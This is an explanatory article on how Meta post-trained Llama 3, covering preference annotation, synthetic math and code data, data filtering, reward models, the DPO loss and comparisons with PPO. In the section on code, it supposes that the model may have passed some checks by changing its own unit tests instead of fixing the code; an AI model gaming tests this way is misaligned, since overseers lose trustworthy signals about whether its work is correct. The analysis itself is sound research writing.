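By 2024, Meta had almost stopped asking people to write answers. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for both generations, said on the Latent Space podcast that Llama 3's post-training had basically no human-written answers. Interconnects reports that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. People mostly wrote prompts, compared responses and, in a new step, improved the better response. Meta still used small amounts of human-curated data for fine-tuning.

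### Pairs from different models

After each round, Meta deployed several models for annotation, and two different models answered each prompt. Meta could train these models on different data mixtures and with different methods, so one might be stronger at code than another. Llama 2's response pairs also came from two variants of the model, but for Llama 3 Meta trained specialist models as well.

Meta made a code expert by branching off from the main pretraining run and training on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. It then post-trained this model mainly on coding data and used it to collect human annotations on code in the later rounds. It also trained a multilingual expert, with 90% multilingual text in its extra pretraining, and used it to collect annotations in languages other than English until the main pretraining run finished. Some annotation therefore began before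 the final pretrained model existed, so those early comparisons can't have included answers from the finished 405B model.

Including a specialist model in the comparison is useful where the general model is weak. For example, if one of the two models is a code expert, at least one response is more likely to contain working code.

The drawback is that the expert's answers are not the ones the policy would write, so a reward model could learn to recognise the expert's good code without learning much about the policy's typical mistakes. If the expert wins most of its comparisons and always adds comments to its code, the reward model may also learn to reward comments as a shortcut. Using several models should make such shortcuts less reliable, though Meta reports no test of this.

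Lambert writes in Interconnects that his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tried and failed to transfer one model's preference data to another on a small paid contract. He gives no details, so this is weak evidence. Meta's expert models also shared much of their pretraining with the main model, which probably made their answers more relevant to it than an unrelated model's would have been.

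Annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response on a four-level scale almost identical to Llama 2's, and Meta trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". Discarding the rest raised the cost of each usable comparison. If a comparison cost about $5.60, the rough figure for Llama 2, and half the pairs were close, each usable one would cost about $11.20. Close pairs became more common as Llama 2 improved, so this cost may well have risen with each round of Llama 3. Pairing quite different models probably helped, because their answers are less likely to be near ties. Meta doesn't report what share it discarded.

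### Editing the better response

After annotators chose the better response, Meta encouraged them to improve it. They could edit it themselves or give the model feedback and have it revise the response. Suppose a user asks for a three-day Rome itinerary without museums, and the better plan still includes the Vatican Museums. The annotator could replace that visit or point out the mistake and let the model fix it.

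The record then ranks three responses from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected. One prompt now provides three ordered pairs, as well as an answer better than any the models first wrote.

The pair of edited and chosen responses may be especially informative. Two responses from different models usually differ in many ways at once, but the two Rome plans would have almost the same length, tone and layout, so a reward model could learn to rank them only by the change the annotator made.

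Ranking an edited response above the original is correct only if the edit improved it, and Meta doesn't mention having a second person compare the two. Editing also takes time that annotators could have spent on more comparisons. Only "a portion" of the preference data has a third response, and Meta doesn't report how large that portion was or how well the reward model did without the third responses.

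### What the comparisons covered

Annotators held conversations with the models and compared responses at each turn. Meta then split every conversation into one example per turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives these figures for the preference data:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
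| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 36 | 271 | 1,000 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 114 | 463 | 1,621 |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 77 | 421 | 1,299 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 47 | 130 | 708 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 45 | 284 | 1,042 |

General English includes factual questions and requests with precise instructions. The table has no row for long documents, which Meta covered mostly with synthetic fine-tuning data because reading them is too tedious for annotators.

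From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the average prompt grew from 31 to 45 tokens and the average response from 234 to 284. Meta takes this as a sign that Llama 3 trained on more complex tasks. The real increase may be larger, because Meta (2024) found that Llama 3's tokenizer produced up to 15% fewer tokens than Llama 2's from the same text. At that rate, 284 tokens would be about 334 under the old tokenizer.

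But much of the increase in length comes from the mix of categories and the choice of baseline. General English prompts average 36 tokens, only five more than Llama 2's prompts, while coding prompts average 114. Responses in Llama 2's last weekly batch already averaged 259 tokens, compared with 271 for general English in Llama 3. Responses can also get longer because many RLHF models drift toward longer outputs. The data covers more kinds of work, but length alone is weak evidence that the ordinary English tasks became much harder.

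Meta gives these shares but no total, and no count for any of the six rounds. In the model card (a short document accompanying the release) for the April models, Meta mentions over 10 million human-annotated examples but doesn't break them down by type or round. In the card for the July release, *Llama 3.1 8B*, it instead mentions over 25 million synthetically generated examples and gives no figure for human annotation.

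The 10 million examples probably represent fewer than 10 million comparisons. Interconnects estimates that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data, based on Llama 2's numbers and on rumours. At $5.60 each, that would buy roughly 1.8 to 3.6 million comparisons, while 10 million would cost $56 million. If each prompt with one response is an example in the card's total, as in the tables in Meta's papers, a single comparison would count as two examples, or three with an edited response. The total could also include human-written prompts or answers.

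### Aiming prompts at weak spots

Llama 2's annotators moved from simple prompts to complex ones. For Llama 3, Meta made prompts more complex after each round and aimed them at areas where the model lagged. Meta also analysed the quality of the incoming data and used human evaluations to refine the prompts and give annotators specific feedback.

One target was steerability, a developer's ability to control a model's response length, format, tone or character through a system prompt. Annotators wrote their own system prompts, then checked whether the models kept following them during a conversation. In one example, the assistant plans meals for a family with two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. It has to plan two or three days at a time, assume three if the user doesn't specify, use leftovers on the second day, ask for approval, and only then provide a grocery list. A model can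 easily write a good first menu and skip the approval step later, so annotators had to judge the conversation as it went on.

The two generations differed in these ways:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote prompts | Annotators | Annotators, while models also generated prompts for synthetic fine-tuning data |
| What annotators compared | Responses from two variants of the chat model | Responses from two different models, sometimes including a specialist |
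| How prompts changed | From simple to complex, with a grid of risks and styles for safety | More complex after each round, aimed at weak areas |
| After the choice | No editing step reported | Annotators improved some chosen responses |
| Pairs Meta left out | An unsafe response preferred to a safe one | Chosen response only slightly or marginally better |

One reason to work in rounds is that a developer can choose new prompts to target the latest model's weaknesses, and this doesn't depend on how fresh the responses are. Meta couldn't know what the fourth model would be bad at before training it. Lambert suggests in Interconnects that repeated rounds are probably mostly practical, because annotation companies deliver data in rounds and small training runs let a developer check that the project is on track. Even if he is right, the developer can use each check to choose the next prompts.

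Meta does not report collecting the same number of comparisons on untargeted prompts in any round, so the benefit of targeting is unknown. Its accounts of mathematics, code and tool use do show how targeting worked in practice.

### Mathematics: questions from people, solutions from the model

As math questions get harder, there are fewer of them to train on, and even fewer come with a worked solution. Meta drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, identified the ones the model was weak in, and asked people for questions that required those skills. It also converted mathematical text from the pretraining data into questions and answers.

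Llama 3 then generated several step-by-step solutions to each question. Meta kept the solutions with correct final answers and also had Llama 3 judge whether the steps were valid.

A solution can reach the right answer by a bad method. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 correctly gives 1/4, but the same method wrongly reduces 13/34 to 1/4. Meta therefore trained separate reward models to evaluate final results and individual steps, and used them to remove solutions with incorrect reasoning. These models were meant to detect mistakes, whereas the main reward model predicts people's preferences.

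Filtering by correct answers tends to favour easy questions, because questions the model never solves are left out. For harder questions, Meta used Monte Carlo tree search to build solutions one step at a time, trying several ways to continue and spending more effort on those that the step-level reward model scored highly. Meta also had the model correct its own wrong solutions and solve some problems with a mix of text and Python code, so that running the code could expose faulty reasoning.

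People helped decide what the model was trained on, while automatic checks did most of the answer selection. Meta doesn't report how many questions people supplied or how much the model improved on the targeted skills.

### Code: why the model needed an outside check

During development, Meta found that Llama 3 had trouble following coding instructions, made syntax errors, wrote incorrect programs and struggled to fix bugs. More human annotation could in theory have solved these problems. Meta collected some, using the code expert, but relied heavily on synthetic examples because they were cheaper and didn't depend on annotators' expertise. It generated more than 2.7 million of them for supervised fine-tuning.

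In Meta's first experiments, training the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. The 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger, more capable model, but the 405B model had no larger one to learn from.

To address this, Meta added feedback from running the code. Meta gave the model random pieces of code and had it write programming problems inspired by them. The model then solved each problem, with comments explaining its reasoning. Meta checked each solution with a parser and a linter, which detect errors without running a program. The model also wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected output, and Meta ran them. If anything failed, Meta gave the model the error message and had it revise the solution. Meta kept only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million. Around 20% of solutions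 were wrong at first but passed after revision.

Repeating the process let a stronger model generate better examples for the next round. But the failed first attempt suggests that each round also needed information the model couldn't supply. This came from running the code in coding tasks, and from people's comparisons in ordinary conversation. Meta gives no figures for the failed attempt, so it isn't clear how general this finding is.

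Running the code was also an imperfect check, because the model wrote its own tests and could change them after a failure. If a program should include the last day of a month but both the program and the test leave it out, the program passes. Some of the 20% may have passed because the model changed a test instead of fixing the code.

For languages with less training data, such as PHP, Meta had the model translate programs from more common languages, then checked the syntax and ran the results. Documentation was harder to verify because it can't be run, so Meta had the model describe existing code, reconstruct the code from the description alone, and compare the reconstruction with the original. A poor description would probably leave out something the model needed to rebuild the code. This approach produced about 1.2 million dialogues on documentation, explanation, debugging and related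 tasks.

### Tool use: judging one message at a time

Meta trained Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and scientific queries. One answer may require several messages. To compare the populations of two cities, for example, the model might search for each city, calculate the difference in Python and then write a reply. An annotator who judged only the final reply might miss a bad search at the start.

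Annotators therefore compared two possible messages at each step. If both had major problems, the annotators edited one. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Annotators couldn't rank or edit tool outputs. This procedure may explain why responses in the "reasoning and tools" category average only 130 tokens, since a message may contain only a search query.

Meta first fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples from earlier Llama 3 versions so that annotators would have less to correct. It removed around 30% of the examples of simple tool use because they had tool calls that wouldn't run or other formatting problems. As the model improved, the annotators' tasks became harder. They began with single requests, moved on to tool use within a conversation, and finally judged tasks with several steps and data analysis.

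Meta also had to teach the model when not to use a tool. It added easy maths problems and factual questions that were answered directly, even though the system prompt made tools available. Without such examples, a model trained mostly on successful searches might use search even for simple arithmetic such as 2 + 2.

### Filtering each round's data

Meta credited some of its biggest improvements in model quality to careful curation of this data and repeated checks on human annotations, but published no figures to support this. Careful filtering was clearly necessary because most of the training examples came from models, so a pattern in one round's answers could become stronger in the next.

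In the early rounds, the data contained too many emojis and exclamation marks. Meta wrote rules to remove or modify such examples. It also limited how often phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" appeared, to make the model less apologetic.

Next, it used models to sort the data. A fine-tuned Llama 3 8B assigned each example a broad topic, such as mathematical reasoning, and a narrower one, such as geometry and trigonometry. Meta then measured quality in two ways:

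| Method | What counted as high quality |
|---|---|
| Reward model | A score in the top quarter |
| Llama 3 rating, general English | Full marks on a three-point scale covering accuracy, instruction following and tone |
| Llama 3 rating, code | Full marks on a two-point scale covering bugs and the user's intention |

The reward model and Llama 3 often disagreed. Meta kept an example if either rated it highly, because this rule found the largest share of good examples in Meta's internal tests. If, for example, each found 60% of the good examples and wrongly accepted 10% of the bad ones, and their mistakes were independent, this rule would find 84% of the good examples but also accept 19% of the bad ones. The rule is reasonable when good examples are scarce, but less so when more are easy to generate.

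Using both methods may also have kept difficult prompts from being filtered out. Reward scores fell on Llama 2's later, apparently harder prompts, so keeping only the top quarter by reward score could favour easy ones. A difficult example that missed that cutoff could still be kept if Llama 3 rated it highly.

Meta also scored difficulty in two ways. It had Llama 3 70B tag the intentions in each prompt, assuming that prompts with more intentions are more complex. For example, a request to translate a letter, shorten it and make it more polite has three intentions. The count is an imperfect measure, because a request to prove a hard theorem has only one. Meta also had Llama 3 rate the difficulty of each conversation on a three-point scale.

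Finally, Meta removed near-duplicates. It grouped conversations by meaning and sorted each group by quality multiplied by difficulty. Starting at the top, it kept a conversation only if its similarity to every one already kept was below a threshold. Here is an invented group with a threshold of 0.90, where 1 is the highest possible similarity:

| Request | Quality × difficulty | Highest similarity to one already kept | Result |
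|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a cheap week in Japan for a wheelchair user | 3 × 3 = 9 | None kept yet | Keep |
| Plan a cheap week in Japan | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.94 | Remove |
| Compare rail passes for two routes in Japan | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.68 | Keep |
| Find the cheapest rail pass in Japan | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.92 | Remove |

When requests are similar, the method keeps the more demanding one, even if the easier one has a better answer, as in the last row. This seems sensible for a model that already handles the easy versions well. Meta describes these steps for its post-training data in general and doesn't say which it applied to the preference comparisons.

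Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 score some coding examples, with one point for correctness and one for style, and kept only those that earned both. This filter worsened benchmark results, mainly because it removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the responses to the hardest problems until they earned both points, so those prompts could stay in the data. For Llama 4, Meta used Llama models as judges to remove more than half of the "easy" examples, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026).

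## Llama 3, 2024: the training steps repeated in each round

In every round of Llama 3's post-training, Meta trained a new reward model, used it to choose the best of several answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on those answers and on synthetic ones. It then trained that model on the preference comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model in its loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes these stages:

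| Stage | Starting point | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Pretrained model | All clear comparisons so far |
| SFT | Pretrained model | Selected answers, synthetic examples and a little human-curated data |
| DPO | The new SFT model | Mostly the newest clear comparisons |

"Clear" comparisons are those in which annotators rated the preferred response "significantly better" or "better" than the other. Fine-tuning started from the pretrained model rather than the previous round's chat model, so earlier versions could influence later ones only through the data, as with Llama 2.

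### The reward model

Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, both built from the chat model. For Llama 3, Meta describes one reward model that covers different capabilities and is built from the pretrained model. With Llama 2, Meta had been concerned that the reward models and the chat model should have the same factual knowledge. Llama 3's reward model and policy should still have roughly the same knowledge, because both start from the same pretrained model. Meta reports no comparison between building a reward model from the chat model and building it from the pretrained model.

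Some prompts came with three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. Meta put the prompt and all its responses into a single sequence instead of repeating the prompt for each response. The average example in the preference data has 1,042 tokens, of which 284 are the response. At that length, three separate examples would take 3,126 tokens, while one combined sequence takes about 1,610. Meta shuffled the responses, presumably so that the reward model couldn't learn to score them by position. In Meta's tests, using combined sequences was more efficient than using separate examples and no less accurate.

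Meta kept Llama 2's reward-model loss but dropped the margin for stronger preferences because it had seen "diminishing improvements after data scaling", though it gives no figures. This makes sense because, with enough comparisons, a reward model can learn how wide the gap in scores should be from how consistently people choose. The standard loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2 if 90% of annotators prefer one kind of answer to another, and at 4.6 if 99% do. Meta had also discarded the two weaker ratings, so a margin could now distinguish only "better" from "significantly better". For Llama 2, the margin had added at most half a point of accuracy.

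### Choosing among 10 to 30 answers

For each prompt collected during annotation, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Sampling 30 answers instead of 10 takes three times as much compute for a fairly small gain in the best score.

The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round. Meta could also use the model that was best at a particular capability, and it used the code expert for coding prompts.

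In later rounds, Meta added system prompts that steered the answers toward a certain tone, style or format. In one of Meta's examples, the model wrote a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. Without a system prompt, its code stored a full table of results. With one, the code kept only the last two results and had comments and clearer variable names. Rejection sampling can't produce such an improvement by itself, because the reward model can't choose a commented answer if none of 20 answers has comments.

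*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't specify whether the system prompt stayed in the training example. If Meta removed it, the model would learn to write commented code without being told to, much as Llama 2 learned to give safer answers through context distillation. Otherwise, the model would mainly learn to follow such instructions.

Generating this many answers with a 405-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computation. Meta used PagedAttention, which manages the memory that holds a model's intermediate results while it generates text, and lets all answers to one prompt share the stored results for that prompt. Meta also set a maximum answer length and started a request only when there was enough memory for an answer that long. Together these steps more than doubled the number of answers Meta could generate in a given time.

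### Supervised fine-tuning

Meta then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers and the other examples. Meta computed the loss only on the answers, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce the prompts. For the largest models, this took 8,500 to 9,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. These settings worked well across rounds and data mixes. According to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), the vast majority of the examples were synthetic.

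The mix of subjects was quite different from that of the comparisons:

| Category | Share of SFT examples | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.7% | 82.0% |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.2% | 5.9% |
| Code | 14.9% | 6.9% |
| Exam-like questions | 8.1% | No separate category |
| Multilingual | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Long context | 0.1% | No separate category |

Meta apparently relied more on fine-tuning for code and reasoning, where it could check many answers automatically. Each category's share of the data is only a rough guide to its importance, because Meta trained several times on some high-quality sources and used only part of others.

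Fine-tuning on good answers doesn't directly teach a model to avoid bad ones. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70B Llama 2-Chat on correct solutions to school maths problems. The probability of its incorrect solutions also rose, ending up close to that of the correct ones. Two solutions to the same problem share most of their vocabulary and layout, so training on one makes the other more likely. DPO also trains on the rejected response, so it can separate the two.

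### From the KL-penalized reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same KL-penalized goal as PPO:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is a response written by the policy, and r is the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, which for Llama 3 is presumably the new SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty, again scaled by β.

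This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%, A has a reward of 0 and B of 0.1, and β is 0.1. B's probability is multiplied by e, about 2.72, and then divided by Z(x), so the best policy writes B 64% of the time.

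Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their rewards. Putting the remaining terms into the ordinary reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

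loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x) ) − log( π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x) ) ] )

The policy's own probabilities now replace the reward model's scores, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons without generating answers during training.

Meta set β to 0.1. These cases show how the loss behaves at that setting:

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | β × gap | Loss |
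|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Training starts at the first row, where the policy and the reference model are identical. In the second row, the policy is about 7 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The gap between the two log-ratios is 5, which multiplying by β reduces to 0.5. σ(0.5) is 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. In the last row, the policy favors the rejected response more than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives such pairs more weight, here 0.62 compared with 0.38 for the second row.

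A trained DPO policy can also score answers, using β times the log-ratio as the reward, but Meta still trained a separate reward model in each round to select answers for fine-tuning. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) gives a reason to do this. It describes the policy's scores as generalising less well than a separate reward model's. In its experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, however, repeated DPO improved on the starting model with either kind of score.

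### Keeping the chosen answers likely

The second and third rows of the table have the same loss, but in the third the policy has become less likely to write the chosen response. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the probability of both can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, which perhaps nobody has judged.

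Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can do harm. When they trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word answer, the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. When they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Some probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

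Meta's remedy was to add a second term to the loss:

total loss = DPO loss − 0.2 × log π(chosen|x)

The added term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. It is lower when that response is more likely, so the second row of the table now scores better than the third. Meta describes the term as similar to one used by Pang and colleagues, who divided theirs by the length of the response.

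They trained the 70B Llama 2-Chat on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions and tested it on GSM8K. Plain DPO reached 61.8%, and DPO with the added term reached 73.1% on the same pairs. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions before applying plain DPO gave only 60.3%, so an earlier SFT stage did not replace the added term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends adding the term to DPO for reasoning, with equal weight on the DPO loss and the added term.

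The fine-tuning term may not be the best protection against displacement in other tasks. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, removing the pairs most responsible for displacement worked better than adding such a term. In those pairs, the model's internal representations of the two responses were very similar. Meta discarded comparisons with a weak preference, but that filter can miss such pairs, because an annotator can strongly prefer one of two nearly identical answers.

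An edited answer and its original may differ in only one sentence, which makes the pair informative for a reward model but possibly risky for DPO. Similar wording doesn't necessarily mean a high risk, since Razin and colleagues found that simpler measures of similarity failed to identify the harmful pairs. Meta doesn't report whether it used the edited responses in DPO.

### Leaving out the formatting tokens

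Chat models also write special tokens that mark where a message starts, where it should be sent and where it ends. Chosen and rejected responses both contain these tokens, so DPO trains the model to make the same tokens more likely in the chosen response and less likely in the rejected one.

Meta found that including these tokens could make models repeat the end of an answer or stop abruptly. It hypothesized that the conflict between the two responses caused this. The model continues after finishing its answer if training makes the token that ends a message too unlikely, and may stop mid-sentence if training makes that token too likely.

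Meta removed the special tokens from both responses when it calculated the DPO loss, so the comparison covered only the text. The model still had to use the tokens correctly, which it had learned in supervised fine-tuning. Meta says the added likelihood term also helped preserve the right format. The paper gives no measurements for either change.

### Why DPO needed the newest comparisons

Meta trained its reward model on the clear comparisons from every round, but ran DPO mainly on the latest ones for each capability. PPO scores new answers throughout training, whereas DPO uses pairs that are fixed in advance. If the policy starts writing a new kind of bad answer during DPO, no pair contains it, so the loss doesn't penalize it.

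*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three possible answers. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The only comparison prefers A to B. Any policy that never writes B has the lowest possible DPO loss, including one that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time. PPO would rule this out because the KL penalty for writing C is infinite. The case is extreme, but it shows that the DPO loss may not depend on most of what a policy writes, even though its derivation starts from an objective with a KL penalty.

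Recent pairs reduce this risk because they are closer to the current policy's outputs. If the model from round three starts many answers with a long disclaimer, DPO can discourage these disclaimers only after annotators have compared answers with and without them.

Repeating the cycle therefore restores part of the benefit PPO gets from continuous sampling. The correction comes only once per round instead of throughout training. But people judge the new answers in each round, whereas PPO relies on a reward model that may share the policy's mistakes.

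Xu and colleagues tested how much repetition helps on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They first fine-tuned it on safe answers. Then they trained it with DPO on an existing set of safety comparisons, with repeated DPO on its own new answers, or with PPO. A reward model labelled the new answers, and separate models measured the results:

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
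| DPO on existing comparisons | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Two rounds were enough to match PPO on safety, but the answers were still far less helpful. The gap was smaller on general dialogue, where GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than ordinary DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%. Against repeated DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%. The rest were ties.

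More rounds also mean more data and more training, which could explain some of the benefit. Pang and colleagues partly controlled for this. Their first round raised the GSM8K score from 55.6% to 73.1%, and their second raised it to 78.0%. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%. The prompts were the same throughout, so answers from the new model apparently helped more than extra answers from the old one. However, the second round continued training from the first round's model, while Meta restarted from the pretrained one. The gains also shrank quickly, and the fourth round added only half a point.

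Meta used DPO to train a new SFT model in each round, but even the newest preference pairs came from the best models of earlier rounds, sometimes including a specialist. In the standard procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model generates both responses in every pair. Because of this difference, Meta claims only that the recent data conformed "better" to the policy's own outputs.

Older comparisons were less of a problem for the reward model because it had to rank a wide range of answers. Wolf and colleagues' simulation had also supported pooling the data from all rounds. DPO, by contrast, changes the probability of the responses in its data, so training on old pairs would use some of the training to separate responses that the current policy might never generate.

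### Averaging models from different runs

At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averaged the parameters of models from experiments with different data or training settings. If a parameter is 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38 in three models, it becomes 0.34 in the combined model. The combined model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models, whereas averaging the outputs of three models requires running all three.

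Averaging can work for models fine-tuned from the same starting point because their parameters remain close together. It would normally ruin unrelated networks, since the same parameter can have a different function in each. The usual explanation for the benefit is that averaging partly cancels the quirks each run picks up from its data and settings, while keeping the improvements the runs share.

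For Llama 2, Meta trained several candidates for each version and chose between them. Averaging models for Llama 3 uses more of the training experiments and avoids relying on a single model whose high score may have been due to chance. Meta doesn't report how many models it averaged or how much averaging helped. Interconnects counts model averaging, along with small changes to the loss, among the details that bring marginal gains and matter less than the main loop.

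### DPO or PPO

Meta still used PPO for the first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024. Its release post lists SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO as the post-training methods for the 8B and 70B chat models, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* gives the same list. Meta's July post on Llama 3.1 lists only SFT, rejection sampling and DPO for each round. The six-round procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which reports results only for Llama 3.1, also has no PPO stage. Meta therefore seems to have dropped PPO between the two releases. It hasn't explained how it combined PPO and DPO in April.

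The April post credited PPO and DPO together with large improvements in reasoning and coding. Meta had noticed that a model sometimes wrote a correct line of reasoning for a question it usually got wrong. In Meta's view, the model could produce the right answer but couldn't select it, and training on preferences taught it how. This explanation supports training on preferences, but it doesn't favour PPO or DPO.

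By July, Meta had found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of instruction following such as IFEval. It also described reinforcement learning algorithms as generally less stable and harder to scale. DPO needs only a policy and a reference model, while PPO typically also uses a reward model and a value model, which estimates future reward. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so four models of that size would take 3.2 terabytes before counting the extra memory for training.

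Meta still trained a reward model and generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt for rejection sampling, so using DPO didn't save as much work as it usually does. But Meta could generate all the answers before training instead of pausing to generate more after every update, which had been a bottleneck in Llama 2's PPO stage.

A member of the post-training team, quoted by Interconnects, gave the more practical reason that the loop of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO had performed best and was easy to reproduce. Groups working on code, maths and other skills could each prepare data separately and feed it into the same loop. That is a considerable advantage for a large team, even if a more complicated algorithm might do slightly better.

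Lambert argues in Interconnects that online methods like PPO can reach higher performance than DPO, but that DPO is easier to scale. He cites a study he worked on, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), in which Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on the same five preference datasets. PPO averaged 0.7 points higher across their benchmarks. It was 2.9 points better on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The two were almost equal on instruction following, where Meta had found DPO stronger.

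Xu and colleagues got much worse results with DPO on competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter code model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After ordinary DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Repeated DPO reached only 3.2%. But Xu and colleagues' DPO loss lacked the likelihood term that Meta added to keep good answers probable, so Meta's version might not have failed in this way.

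Neither comparison reproduces Meta's conditions. Ivison and colleagues used fixed public datasets, which put DPO at a disadvantage that fresh comparisons would reduce, and both teams used far smaller models than the 405B. Meta's finding is more relevant to its choice, but Meta published no scores for the PPO models and didn't disclose how much effort it spent tuning them. Tuning can greatly affect PPO's results. On introductory programming problems, Xu and colleagues' basic PPO setup reduced a code model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while their improved setup raised the same model's rate from 38.6% to 44.4%.

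The choice of algorithm may also have mattered less than the data. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO throughout and changed only the preference dataset, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. That spread is more than ten times PPO's average lead over DPO.

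## Llama 3: the gains Meta reported

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains no score for any of the six rounds. Meta had plotted each Llama 2 version's win rate against ChatGPT, but its Llama 3 results are all for finished models. The paper gives only procedural details about particular rounds. For example, Meta sampled multilingual answers at random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds, but used 0.6 throughout the last round because high temperatures sometimes made the model switch languages for no reason.

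Meta could easily have made a similar chart for Llama 3. When it tested a lower-precision number format for running the 405B model, it compared the reward scores of 100,000 responses produced with the old and new formats. It trusted this comparison more than benchmarks because a model could score well on benchmarks and still occasionally produce corrupted text. Comparing the models from rounds one and six in the same way would at least have shown how much the scores had changed.

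### How people rated the 405B model

Meta's 2024 human evaluation of Llama 3 was more demanding than the one for Llama 2, which left out coding and reasoning. Meta collected about 7,000 prompts in nine sets. Six sets covered single requests in English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, and three covered longer conversations in English, reasoning and coding. About 60% of the prompts were hard, 30% medium and 10% easy. The teams that trained the models had no access to the prompts, so they couldn't tune the models to them.

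Annotators compared two models' responses on a seven-point scale. Only "better" or "much better" counted as a win, so a slight preference counted for neither model. In conversations of 2 to 11 turns, they judged the final response. The table gives the 405B model's wins and losses as percentages of all comparisons:

| Prompts | Against GPT-4 | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
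| English | 24.1 won, 23.6 lost | 22.1 won, 24.8 lost | 28.0 won, 20.5 lost |
| Reasoning | 20.5 won, 26.0 lost | 16.8 won, 30.1 lost | 18.9 won, 26.4 lost |
| Coding | 28.0 won, 24.2 lost | 22.0 won, 28.0 lost | 22.4 won, 28.5 lost |
| Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese | 19.7 won, 31.1 lost | 17.4 won, 34.7 lost | 28.0 won, 24.3 lost |
| English conversations | 18.0 won, 15.8 lost | 15.4 won, 23.6 lost | 26.0 won, 16.0 lost |
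| Reasoning conversations | 25.0 won, 18.0 lost | 16.0 won, 27.4 lost | 24.0 won, 27.4 lost |
| Coding conversations | 30.4 won, 21.0 lost | 18.2 won, 38.2 lost | 20.8 won, 30.8 lost |

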